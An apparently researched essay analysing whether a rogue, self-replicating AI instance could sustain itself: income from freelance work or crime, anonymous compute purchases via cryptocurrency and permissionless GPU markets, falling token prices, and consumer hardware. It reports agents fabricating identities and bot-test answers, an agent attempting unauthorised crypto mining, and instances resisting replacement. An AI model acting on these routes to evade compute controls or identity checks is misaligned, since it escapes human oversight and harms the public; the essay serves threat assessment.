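The better outcomes tend to involve human help. *I gave my AI agent $50*, a post on the founders' forum Indie Hackers, describes an agent that set out to earn $750 for a Mac mini and, according to its owner, succeeded. It sold a collection of prompts and made $3.55 on the first day. Sales picked up after the owner's Reddit post drew more than 200,000 views. Qu and colleagues cite a man who reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $29 a day, too little to rent an H100 but enough to buy another $4,000 computer every five months, if the income lasted.

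An instance could also sell services to other agents, which can pay automatically, but that market is tiny. AgentMarketIndex's *Where AI agent services actually make money* found 96,056 services with measurable use in the 30 days to 2 December 2026. Multiplying each service's calls by its list price gives a total of $74,931, or 78 cents per service. Even if buyers paid full list price, that would cover the rent of only about 55 H100s over that period.

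Simulated businesses allow longer trials. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran an online shop for a simulated year from the same starting money, and the best finished with 1,264 times as much as the worst. Closed models took the top four places. In *Business Arena* (2026), only four of 15 model families kept their starting capital in all ten runs. Both results fit the relative reading of "capable", since models that anyone can download generally trail closed ones.

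In the simulated company of *CEO-Bench* (2026), most models struggled to avoid bankruptcy. A fixed set of rules for prices, quotas and capacity, which made no language model calls, ended with $15.76 million, more than any of the models. If real markets offered similar opportunities, an instance could write such a program once and run it for almost nothing, though others could easily copy a strategy that simple.

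### How competition squeezes the surplus

If a model good enough to earn a steady income appears, legitimate firms will have it too, or something better. A firm gains from renting another accelerator as long as the accelerator's work is worth more than its rent, so firms would keep bidding and rents would rise towards the value of the work. By this reasoning, Patel argues that if a model as good as a human software engineer ran on one H100, the chip should cost roughly $250,000 per year. A rogue instance with the same model would pay everything it earned in rent, and one with a weaker model would earn less and go broke.

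The price of the work would fall at the same time. The Remote Labor Index values projects at what humans charged for them, but a client who can get the same floor plan from a hosted model for $50 in tokens has no reason to pay $600. Mazeika and colleagues track this with autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when the cheapest competent worker, human or AI, does each one. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was already shifting as AI use grew. A lone copy is at a disadvantage in this market because its tokens could cost seven or eight times what a provider with full batches charges.

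In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) complained that researchers were neglecting the threat. One commenter gave a further version of the argument, replying that if an agent could earn more than it cost to run, a human owner could keep the difference. Companies would therefore run such agents for profit before any ran by themselves, and a rogue instance would enter every profitable market late.

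These arguments are stronger against growth than against survival. Competition pushes the surplus towards zero, but an instance with no surplus still breaks even. It also has no wages or dividends to pay, so it can keep working at a margin that would make a firm close. A rogue instance as efficient as its competitors could therefore persist for years without affording a second machine. A less efficient one would have to find work that bigger operators overlook. Qu and colleagues similarly say that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time.

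Rents rise only after firms have noticed what a new model can do and put it to work. An instance that earned Patel's $250,000 a year while H100s still rented for $46 a day would have about $640 a day left after rent, enough to save a month's rent for another copy in just over two days. At that rate, ten doublings would take about three weeks. Customers would run out long before that, and a model that good would probably be available to paying users before a rogue instance ran on it. Even so, the competition argument describes where rents settle, and a fast-growing population could do much of its growing before then.

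An instance that already owns its machine is also partly protected from rising demand for computing. Higher demand raises the price of the next machine, but electricity for the current one still costs $1.44 a day.

The most common reply is that some income is closed to law-abiding users. Legitimate firms do not bid for accelerators to commit fraud or extortion, so the proceeds of such crimes do not push up rents as the value of software engineering does. Hosted models also come with restrictions. Anthropic, for example, routes many cybersecurity requests to less capable models. But human criminals face those restrictions too, and many will be using the same open-weight models as a rogue instance, so the two compete on roughly equal terms. Qu and colleagues expect that an agent rewarded for revenue may drift into illegal work because it pays better, even if its developer did not intend this.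 Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports a small precedent, in which researchers affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training. However, mining on someone else's machine is closer to stealing computing power than to earning money for it.

The income an instance could earn from crime is the least certain number in the calculation. No experiment measures it. Some people make a living from crime, but that shows only that the income is above zero for people with experience and accomplices.

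### Identity checks and permissionless GPU markets

Even a profitable instance has to pay someone to rent it a machine. Participants in the 2024 debate on Segerie's essay disagreed about whether anyone could block such payments. One sceptic conceded that it would be hard to stop AI agents from committing crimes, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. He also argued that rogue agents would be easier to detect and shut down the more work they did.

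Others doubted that rogue instances could easily be stopped at the point of purchase. Restricting access to legitimate computing power would require controlling who could buy or rent a server with eight H100s, and one participant said they had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check. At August 2026 prices, renting those three servers would cost about $1,100 a day.

Hjalmar Wijk, who helped write the 2023 definition of autonomous replication, considered other ways a rogue AI agent could get GPUs. People could buy or rent them in many places with minimal checks. An agent could recruit people to buy gaming cards in shops, receive deliveries through intermediaries, or set up sham AI companies to order accelerators. Some hosting providers would ask few questions, and small installations in ordinary office buildings would use too little power to stand out. If the United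 States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep theirs loose to attract business. Still, Wijk thought the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and he expected their access to worsen as manufacturers became more careful about who received new chips.

The sceptic mainly argued that a world able to agree on a serious slowdown in AI development could also agree to restrict computing power for rogue agents. His opponents agreed that this would reduce the danger, but thought that cutting the agents off completely might be harder than the slowdown itself. A slowdown that held back legitimate firms would also remove some of the bidders for computing power who would otherwise price a rogue instance out.

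Since then, payment without an identity has become easier. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent has no legal identity and so struggles to open a bank account, but anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend cryptocurrency. They list services that sell model access for cryptocurrency, cloud providers that have begun to sell servers this way, and protocols such as x402 that let software pay without human involvement. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview with the founder of one such project, Conway, whose agents pay for their own servers from cryptocurrency wallets. He said thousands were already running and some had used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This is a promoter's account, and it is better evidence of how easily agents spend money than of whether they earn it.

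A market of this kind is permissionless, meaning that a buyer needs money but no approved account. The large cloud companies' identity checks do not apply there, and a rule binding every small seller in every country would be difficult to enforce. The checks still raise costs, because an instance that must pay an intermediary to pass them, or rent from a seller who charges extra for discretion, needs more income to break even than a legitimate customer does. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control will affect how common self-funding agents are but will not prevent them altogether. This conclusion supports much of the hardware-cost objection, which concerns how many such agents there could be.

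Earning may be easier to block than spending. Upwork's clients, card networks and most employers pay people or companies whose identity somebody has checked. The British tests of self-replication found that models struggled with such checks, and a small experiment in Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* ran into the same obstacle. Two agents were told that they would die when their tokens ran out and that each $100 they earned would buy a million more, much more than the $40 Anthropic charges for a million tokens of Fable 5.2's output. Another model simulated the internet, so no real person was involved. Neither agent earned anything. One looked for honest work until its budget was nearly gone. The other invented a name, birth date, address and phone number when a work platform asked for its identity. It also made up an answer to a test meant to keep out bots, but the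 simulator rejected the answer. Both agents suspected that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do outside one.

A rogue instance can therefore buy computing power anonymously more easily than it can sell its work anonymously. Some customers pay in cryptocurrency and ask no questions, but by AgentMarketIndex's figures the agents' own market is worth only about $2,500 a day, and most other buyers who prefer anonymity are in criminal markets. To earn ordinary freelance income, an instance needs a person, a company or a convincing forgery as a front, which takes a share of the surplus and gives investigators a lead.

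## Falling token prices and rising hardware prices

Premise 2 is that the machines a capable model needs are scarce and expensive. Critics of this premise point out that AI gets cheaper every year, while its defenders point to the price of accelerators. The price of a token at fixed capability, such as the cheapest token from any model that can pass a given exam, has fallen steeply since 2023. The price of a token from the best model on sale fell for a while and has since risen. The hourly rental price of a given machine, such as an H100, seems to have risen in the second half of 2026.

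A rogue instance that runs its own weights on a rented machine pays only the hourly rental price. Token prices still matter because they reflect how much computing a task takes, though providers' profits and batch sizes also affect them.

### The price of a fixed level of skill

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. To measure such declines, Epoch AI chose a benchmark score and identified each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time to get a yearly rate of decline. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam of PhD-level science, at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft,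 scored 53% at $0.12 per million.

How fast token prices fall depends heavily on the skill being measured. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls began after January 2024, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, puts the decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance. It also cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

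Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 figures. These models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low. A September 2026 update instead measures the cost per question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of GPQA Diamond correctly at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question.

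The price of a given level of skill falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye measured a decline of about 75-fold a year when a score was new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. The full study, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and the price does not fall smoothly on all of them. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. If a rogue instance's survival depends on one skill, the cost of that skill could therefore stay level for a year and then drop sharply.

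Other estimates run from far slower to somewhat faster. CatalystNeuro calculated in August 2026, in *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, that a task at fixed capability cost a thirtieth of what it had a year before. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices within market tiers halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for model quality, and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Without the adjustment, comparing each model only with itself, Zhu found a fall of about 10% a year.

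| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token at a fixed score | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at fixed capability | 30-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest answer at a fixed score | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
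| Du | Tokens within a market tier | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | The same model's tokens | 1.1-fold |

Much of the gap probably arises because some estimates track the cheapest model and others track the whole market. Many customers stay with a familiar or well-known model when a cheaper one would do. A rogue instance can pick the cheapest model that does the job, so the estimates of faster price declines are closer to its situation.

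The estimates that hold skill constant all measure it by benchmark scores, which is a weakness. Zhu tested how much this matters by dropping benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated yearly fall in price shifted by 0.49 log points, two-thirds the size of the estimate itself. No benchmark measures the ability to survive without an owner, so the price of that ability could have fallen much more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

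### What a lone copy gains from the fall

Smaller models that match the skill of larger ones help a lone copy as much as they help a provider. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, while a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that scored higher on a test of general knowledge cost $0.08 in September 2024, a 750-fold fall. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and the Llama model about 3 billion, or 58 times fewer. If cost is proportional to size, the smaller size explains a 58-fold fall in price, and other factors explain the remaining 13-fold or so. A lone copy gets the whole 58-fold gain. At 4 bits per weight, the Llama model's weights take up 1.5 GB, compared with 88 GB for GPT-3.

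The investment firm a16z credits this shrinkage largely to better post-training and to training small models on far more text than researchers once thought worthwhile. Anyone who downloads the weights gets both benefits for free. a16z was less sure that quantisation would keep delivering savings, and that doubt looks justified, since Kimi already releases its best model at 4 bits.

Only some improvements in inference software help a lone copy. Speculative decoding speeds up a single conversation, but many other improvements keep chips busy by scheduling requests from thousands of users, which doesn't help an instance with one job.

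Competition between providers lowers token prices by reducing their profit margins. A copy that rents a bare machine pays the machine owner's margin instead, so it gains nothing when companies that sell tokens undercut each other. It also doesn't benefit from any subsidy on tokens. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's post, objected that investors are funding part of the fall in prices, because AI companies are running at a loss. Epoch AI looked in 2025 for evidence that thinner margins explained the drop and found nothing clear either way. Competition does help rogue instances in another way, because it is one reason that companies publish the weights of strong models.

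*The Price of Progress* estimates that better algorithms account for about a 3-fold yearly fall in token prices, which is what remains after subtracting the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This is probably the best available guide to what a lone copy gains each year, though it may be a little high because the remainder also includes gains from software that works only on large batches.

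As Zhu's figure for individual models shows, providers seldom cut the price of a model once it is on sale, so the average price falls mostly because customers move to newer models. An escaped copy that keeps running the same weights on the same machine can lower its costs only through better software. To benefit from the rest of the price decline, it must hand its work to a smaller successor. A criminal's agent could readily switch models, as could a rogue instance that cared only about some outside goal. An instance trying to preserve itself might not be willing to, unless it could train a small model to behave as it does. This matters less for open-weight models that people set loose on purpose, because somebody can always set loose a newer one.

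### The price of the best model

GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it was OpenAI's best model in early 2023, and its successor, GPT-4o, cost $7.50 in May 2024. Both figures are Epoch AI averages that give output tokens a quarter of the weight, so GPT-4o's output cost at most $30 per million tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million for Claude Fable 5.2's output. Output from the best models has therefore become more expensive since 2024, even though every earlier level of capability has become cheap.

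Epoch AI expects the two prices to move further apart. In its study of a possible compute crunch, it argues that a shortage would raise the price of frontier models for those willing to pay, while everyday users would move to smaller ones. It expects those users to keep the abilities they have now, because small models are improving fast enough to match the current frontier soon. Higher frontier prices would support sceptics who think that a rogue instance must keep up with the best models. If a fixed level of skill is enough, the falling price of older abilities is more relevant.

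### Why agents can cost more as tokens get cheaper

The cost of a task is a product:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

If tokens become ten times cheaper and an agent uses twenty times as many, the task costs twice as much. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Epoch AI's Ben Cottier points out that reasoning models often do better the longer they think, so it is usually possible to get a better answer by spending more. Epoch AI has observed that models' responses have grown longer, and that providers can serve a model faster only at a higher cost per token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sees inference costs as a lasting burden because companies can spread the cost of training over all their users but must pay for inference at every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, since the dollar cost of reaching any particular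 capability falls quickly.

Agents add a second multiplier because they work in many steps and must process their whole history at each one. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step job ends with a history of 100,000 tokens, but the agent has read a total of 2.55 million. A 100-step job needs about 10 million. Most of that reading is repetition, which takes little compute with a KV cache. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) assembled a large set of coding-agent sessions in which more than 95% of the input came from the cache. A lone copy can keep a cache too, though it takes up memory, so repeated reading puts it at less of a disadvantage than most other parts of the work.

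A copy running on its own machine takes longer to finish a job when it reasons at length. At 18 tokens a second, the speed of a 27-billion-parameter model on a typical desktop with unified memory, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes under a minute and one of 100,000 tokens takes about an hour and a half. The machine's rent stays the same, but the instance completes far fewer jobs per day when its answers are long.

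Zhu found that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token declined. Roodman and Bye also count dollars per question, but they found a 13-fold yearly fall. The results probably differ because Zhu follows the market, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a set score. Buyers have chosen to spend the savings on longer reasoning and better answers. CatalystNeuro describes the same pattern, in which total spending on AI rises as each unit of it gets cheaper.

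A rogue instance does not have to follow those buyers when a job has a fixed difficulty, such as copying files to a new server. It can use a small model that answers briefly and keep the savings. But when it competes with other bidders for work, it has to spend roughly what they spend on each task.

### More capacity and more demand

Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, measures how much agent work the world's chips could do. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year by the usual measure, the number of simple operations chips perform per second. But agents also need fast links between chips and a lot of memory for their long histories. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) describes an index that takes memory and links into account, and by that index capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold. New chips have evidently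 improved most in the things that agents need. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, conclude more generally that inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

The gain per unit of arithmetic is about 1.8-fold. A lone copy benefits when a single chip holds more memory, since a B300 with 288 GB can hold a model that would otherwise need four H100s. Faster links across a rack of 72 chips help it much less. The 2.6-fold part comes from companies installing more and better chips, which helps rogue instances only if someone has spare chips to rent. The number of chips in the world is certainly growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

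So far, customers have kept providers' machines busy. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate those machines' workload, and that businesses' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. If capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold and machines still became more expensive to rent, demand must have grown even faster.

### What an hour on a machine costs

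In 2025 Erdil assumed a rent of $2 an hour for an H100, and Patel's calculation of August 2026 implies about $1.90. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives higher figures for October, with $2.74 for actual transactions at specialist cloud companies and a median of $3.53 in 36 advertised offers. The sources measure different things, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. An instance on one H100 needs $46 a day to break even at the August rate, $66 at $2.74 an hour and $85 at $3.53. An instance without a long-term contract or a human to negotiate for it would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

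A chip normally gets cheaper to rent as newer ones replace it, but the H100, whose design is two generations old, was still getting more expensive to rent in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The same article lists the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. At that rate, a server with eight B300s, which can hold Kimi K3, would cost about $2,100 a day, or $760,000 a year. Premise 2 is clearly true for a copy of the best open-weight model of July 2026.

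Some smaller machines rent for $0.50 an hour or less. On 14 November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects daily rents from the marketplaces RunPod and Vast.ai, listed the GB10, an Nvidia chip with 119 GB of usable unified memory, at a typical $0.37 an hour. In December, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed an MI300X, an AMD datacenter accelerator with 192 GB, at $0.50 an hour.

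| Machine | Memory | Rent per hour | Rent per day | Rent per GB of memory per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 288 GB | $10.85 (implied price, November) | $260 | 3.8 cents |
| H100 | 80 GB | $2.74 (transactions, October) | $66 | 3.4 cents |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | 96 GB | $1.38 (typical offer, November) | $33 | 1.4 cents |
| MI300X | 192 GB | $0.50 (cheapest offer, December) | $12 | 0.3 cents |
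| GB10 | 119 GB | $0.37 (typical offer, November) | $9 | 0.3 cents |

The first two rows come from price indices and the rest from marketplace offers, which are usually cheaper, so the table exaggerates the gap somewhat. But a more than tenfold difference in the price of memory is hard to explain by the difference in sources alone. Companies pay extra for Nvidia's datacenter chips because the chips can serve many users at once, and a lone copy would leave much of that capacity unused.

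The cheap machines are slow, which limits an instance's growth more than its survival. If a GB10 reads its memory at the 250 GB per second typical of such machines, a million tokens from a single 27-billion-parameter model would cost about $5.80. An H100 at $2.74 an hour could generate them up to 13 times as fast, for about $3.10. The H100 is better value for an instance with plenty of paying work, while the GB10 suits one that earns $10 a day and needs to keep running.

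There are few such machines, though. The GB10 listing consisted of five offers, and the $0.50 MI300X was a single entry in an index of 82. Prices in thin markets also move abruptly. In one week of November, the cheapest offer for an older Nvidia accelerator, the A100, doubled to $0.53 an hour, while the cheapest A10 fell by 71%. On 3 December, 24 of the 82 listings in the second index were at least 20% below their median over the previous 90 days. Rents have therefore risen most clearly for the chips that companies compete for, and the evidence for the rest is mixed. An instance with a week's rent in reserve could easily lose its machine to a sudden price rise. A few hundred instances seeking GB10s at once would exhaust the supply and bid up the price.

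### The memory shortage

A lone rogue instance needs memory more than any other hardware, and memory is in short supply. *Why Is AI Inference Quietly Rewriting the Memory Market?* (Read, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the memory system in June as one of the hardest parts of AI infrastructure. The few manufacturers that make the fast memory used in AI accelerators also make the ordinary memory used in phones and computers, so each production line they devote to AI leaves less for everything else.

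The shortage affects the hardware-cost objection in a way that datacenter rents don't, because it raises the price of machines with a lot of fairly slow memory. Large mixture-of-experts models made it possible to run one copy on such a machine. If the $4,000 computer in the earlier examples rose in price by a quarter, to $5,000, an instance earning $10 a day would need 584 days to buy a second one, up from 467.

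Rents and hardware prices would have to triple every year to cancel a 3-fold yearly improvement in what a machine can do with a given amount of memory, so even a 25% rise in one year would be small by comparison. They have not risen nearly that fast in 2026, so the cost of running a lone copy at a fixed level of skill is still falling. But the shortage also limits how many machines factories can make, and better algorithms cannot quickly make up for that if thousands of instances each need a machine.

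## Consumer graphics cards and unified-memory computers

Shops sell graphics cards that can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, and computers with enough unified memory to hold models several times larger. Either costs a few thousand dollars, while a rented server that can hold Kimi K3 costs about $760,000 a year. If the models that fit on this consumer hardware are good enough for an instance to survive, premise 2 is wrong about price and may be wrong about scarcity.

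### How far one gaming card trails the frontier

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that models that run on one gaming card lag behind the best models of any size by an average of 6 to 12 months, depending on the benchmark.

Somala and Emberson first estimated how large a model each card could hold. In practice, 4-bit weights take about 0.54 bytes per parameter, and the card also needs memory for the cache and supporting software. On an RTX 5090, a 40-billion-parameter model takes 21.6 GB. The cache for an 8,000-token text adds about 7 GB and the software about 2 GB, bringing the total to about 31 GB of the card's 32 GB. They therefore set the limit at 40 billion parameters for the RTX 5090 and 28 billion for the older RTX 4090.

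They then collected the scores of the best open-weight models within each limit and fitted a straight line to those scores over time. They fitted another line to the scores of the best models of any size and measured the average distance between the two lines in months.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 months |
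| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three lags partly measure the same thing, because the index included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The lag was longest on LM Arena, but the small models were gaining about 125 points a year there, compared with 80 for frontier models, so the gap was closing.

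Somala and Emberson warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Their allowance for text is also small for an agent. They noted that reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, which would need about 16 GB of cache. An RTX 5090 would then have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters, unless its cache is unusually compact. However, they excluded models that keep some of their weights in the computer's ordinary memory or use fewer than 4 bits per weight. They expected that including those would narrow the gap modestly but reduce speed or quality.

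The study has had no new edition, to judge by Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research that extends to the end of October 2026. Two comparisons from 2026 give a rough update:

- In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on its index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier. It also has a higher effort setting, so the lag behind the actual frontier was probably longer.
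- On the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 in February. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 and had come out ten months before. The margins of error overlap, but the small model had not clearly caught up.

Both are consistent with a lag of somewhat under a year. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones by only four months on the same index, so requiring a model to fit on a gaming card adds perhaps another half a year. In cybersecurity, which matters to an instance that breaks into computers, even the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by 6 to 7 months in October.

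If surviving takes a fixed level of skill, models that fit on a gaming card might be able to sustain themselves about a year after a frontier model first can, and that lag suggests how much warning people would get. If surviving takes skill close to the frontier, models that fit on a gaming card would never be skilled enough as long as the lag stays constant.

### How quickly capable models shrink

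The lag is short because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models. Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, tried to measure this in *Small models, big threats*. He downloaded scores for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and averaged each model's results on six tests. For each date and target score, he recorded the 25th-percentile size of the models that beat the target, meaning that a quarter of them were smaller.

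The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell for targets from 30% to 50%, and when Puri analyzed each test separately. He acknowledges that many people suspect developers of tuning models to such tests. The data also predate the paper. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the tenfold fall probably describes 2024 better than 2026.

More recent models have shrunk at a similar pace. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Qwen3.5 27B beat it the following spring with less than an eighth of the parameters. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) relays Alibaba's report that its next 27-billion-parameter model outperformed a 397-billion-parameter one from the previous generation on all the major coding benchmarks. The larger model's files take up 807 GB and the smaller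 model's take up 55.6 GB. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, ran a 4-bit version of the smaller model that takes up 16.8 GB.

Models that shrink in this way need less memory but don't necessarily run faster. The 397-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token, while the new one is dense and uses all 27 billion. The new model therefore needs about a fifteenth of the memory but reads 60% more data per token.

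Small models also know fewer facts than large ones. On an Artificial Analysis test that rewards correct recall and penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored -42 and GPT-5 scored -10. Artificial Analysis concluded that a small model can't make up the difference by reasoning for longer. A rogue instance could look up many facts online, but it would have to spend time reading the pages.

*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so an equally capable model would have to be about 19 times smaller to meet Epoch AI's limit of 40 billion. At Puri's rate of a tenfold reduction per year, that would take about 15 months. The forecast therefore extrapolates the trend, and it would fail if part of the trend came from tuning to benchmarks.

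Puri also estimated how much computing power criminals need. He chose past cases, including the Brexit disinformation campaign and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars, and broke each into the text, images and audio that a model would have to generate. He then measured the work on an Nvidia V100, an old datacenter chip, and varied the assumptions. Consumer hardware could handle nearly all the cases. Ten V100s, which he says cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would provide more computing power than his highest estimate for any of them.

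This weakens premise 2 for an instance that supports itself by fraud, because the computing would cost it little. It doesn't show that the fraud would succeed, since Puri assumed models of under 30 billion parameters and concedes that nobody has fully proved them good enough. He also found that ordinary commercial uses, such as transcribing calls, need more computing power than the campaigns do, so a government could hardly make such hardware scarce deliberately without also cutting off legitimate companies.

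### Gaming cards, unified memory and datacenter chips

Some of the measurements below come from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI of how well models on local machines can replace models in datacenters. Its main local machine was an Apple Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip, which Apple also sells in laptops.

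| | Gaming card (RTX 5090) | Unified-memory computer (M4 Max) | Datacenter chip (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | about 1,800 GB/s | 546 GB/s | about 3,300 GB/s |
| Price | under $2,500 to buy (August 2025) | about $9 a day to rent a similar machine, the GB10 (November 2026) | about $66 a day to rent (October 2026) |
| Power draw | 575 W (rated) | 245 to 305 W (measured) | up to 700 W (rated) |
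| Largest model at 4 bits | about 40 billion parameters | about 220 billion | about 130 billion |
| Speed limit for a dense 27-billion-parameter model | 133 tokens/s | 40 tokens/s | 244 tokens/s |
| Measured speed | 60 to 80 tokens/s for GLM-4.7-Flash, on older 24 GB cards | 13.4 seconds per query for a Qwen3-30B agent | 1.2 seconds per query for the same agent, on eight chips |

The model sizes use Epoch AI's allowances for the cache and software. The operating system would slightly reduce the figure for the M4 Max. Each speed limit is the memory bandwidth divided by the 13.5 GB that such a model takes up. The gaming-card speeds come from Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 5* (2026), a blog comparison of local models.

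The RTX 5090's price predates the worst of the memory shortage, so a buyer in December 2026 probably pays more. At $2,500, a card that lasted four years would cost $1.71 a day, and electricity at 15 cents per kWh would add $2.07. An instance would need a little under $4 a day to break even, not counting the rest of the computer. The M4 Max uses only about a dollar's worth of electricity a day.

The table shows the main trade-off of unified memory. The M4 Max has four times as much memory as the gaming card but reads it less than a third as fast. A dense model that filled the M4 Max's memory, at about 119 GB, would generate fewer than five tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models suit it much better because they use only a fraction of their stored parameters for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, stores about 120 billion parameters and uses at most 20 billion per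 token. It is too large for an RTX 5090 but fits on the M4 Max, where its maximum speed is at least 50 tokens per second. Somala and Emberson acknowledge that counting only models that fit entirely on a gaming card puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage.

Unified-memory computers also differ in which part of inference they do fastest. In *Import AI 432*, Clark describes an experiment by Exo Labs, which makes software for running models at home. Nvidia's DGX Spark, built around the GB10 chip, had four times the computing power of a Mac Studio but a third of its memory bandwidth. The Spark is therefore quicker at reading a prompt, and the Mac is quicker at writing an answer. Exo Labs connected the two and divided the work accordingly. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the pair finished 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone and 1.9 times as fast as the Spark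 alone. An instance that has to read a lot of new text would do better with a Spark than one would expect from the computer's low bandwidth.

When running a single copy, a datacenter chip outperformed a consumer chip by less than its specifications imply. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave an Nvidia B200 and the M4 Max the same models and one question at a time. The B200 achieved 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule. Since energy is power multiplied by time, the B200 must have answered only about 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast, although it has nearly 15 times the memory bandwidth. When it handled 64 questions at once, it used 12 to 20 times less energy per question, which helps explain why companies pay a premium for such chips.

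Agents are harder to run on consumer machines. In tests of multi-step tasks with tools, the M4 Max desktop took about 11 times as long per query as a server with eight H100s running the same models. Some of the difference comes from using eight chips instead of one, but a customer with a deadline would notice the delay either way.

### How many capable machines people own

Most computers can't run models of this kind. Clark reports that the security company Dreadnode built a prototype of malware that uses a small model on the victim's own machine. Dreadnode said the technique worked only on high-end workstations and on a new class of Windows PCs with dedicated AI hardware.

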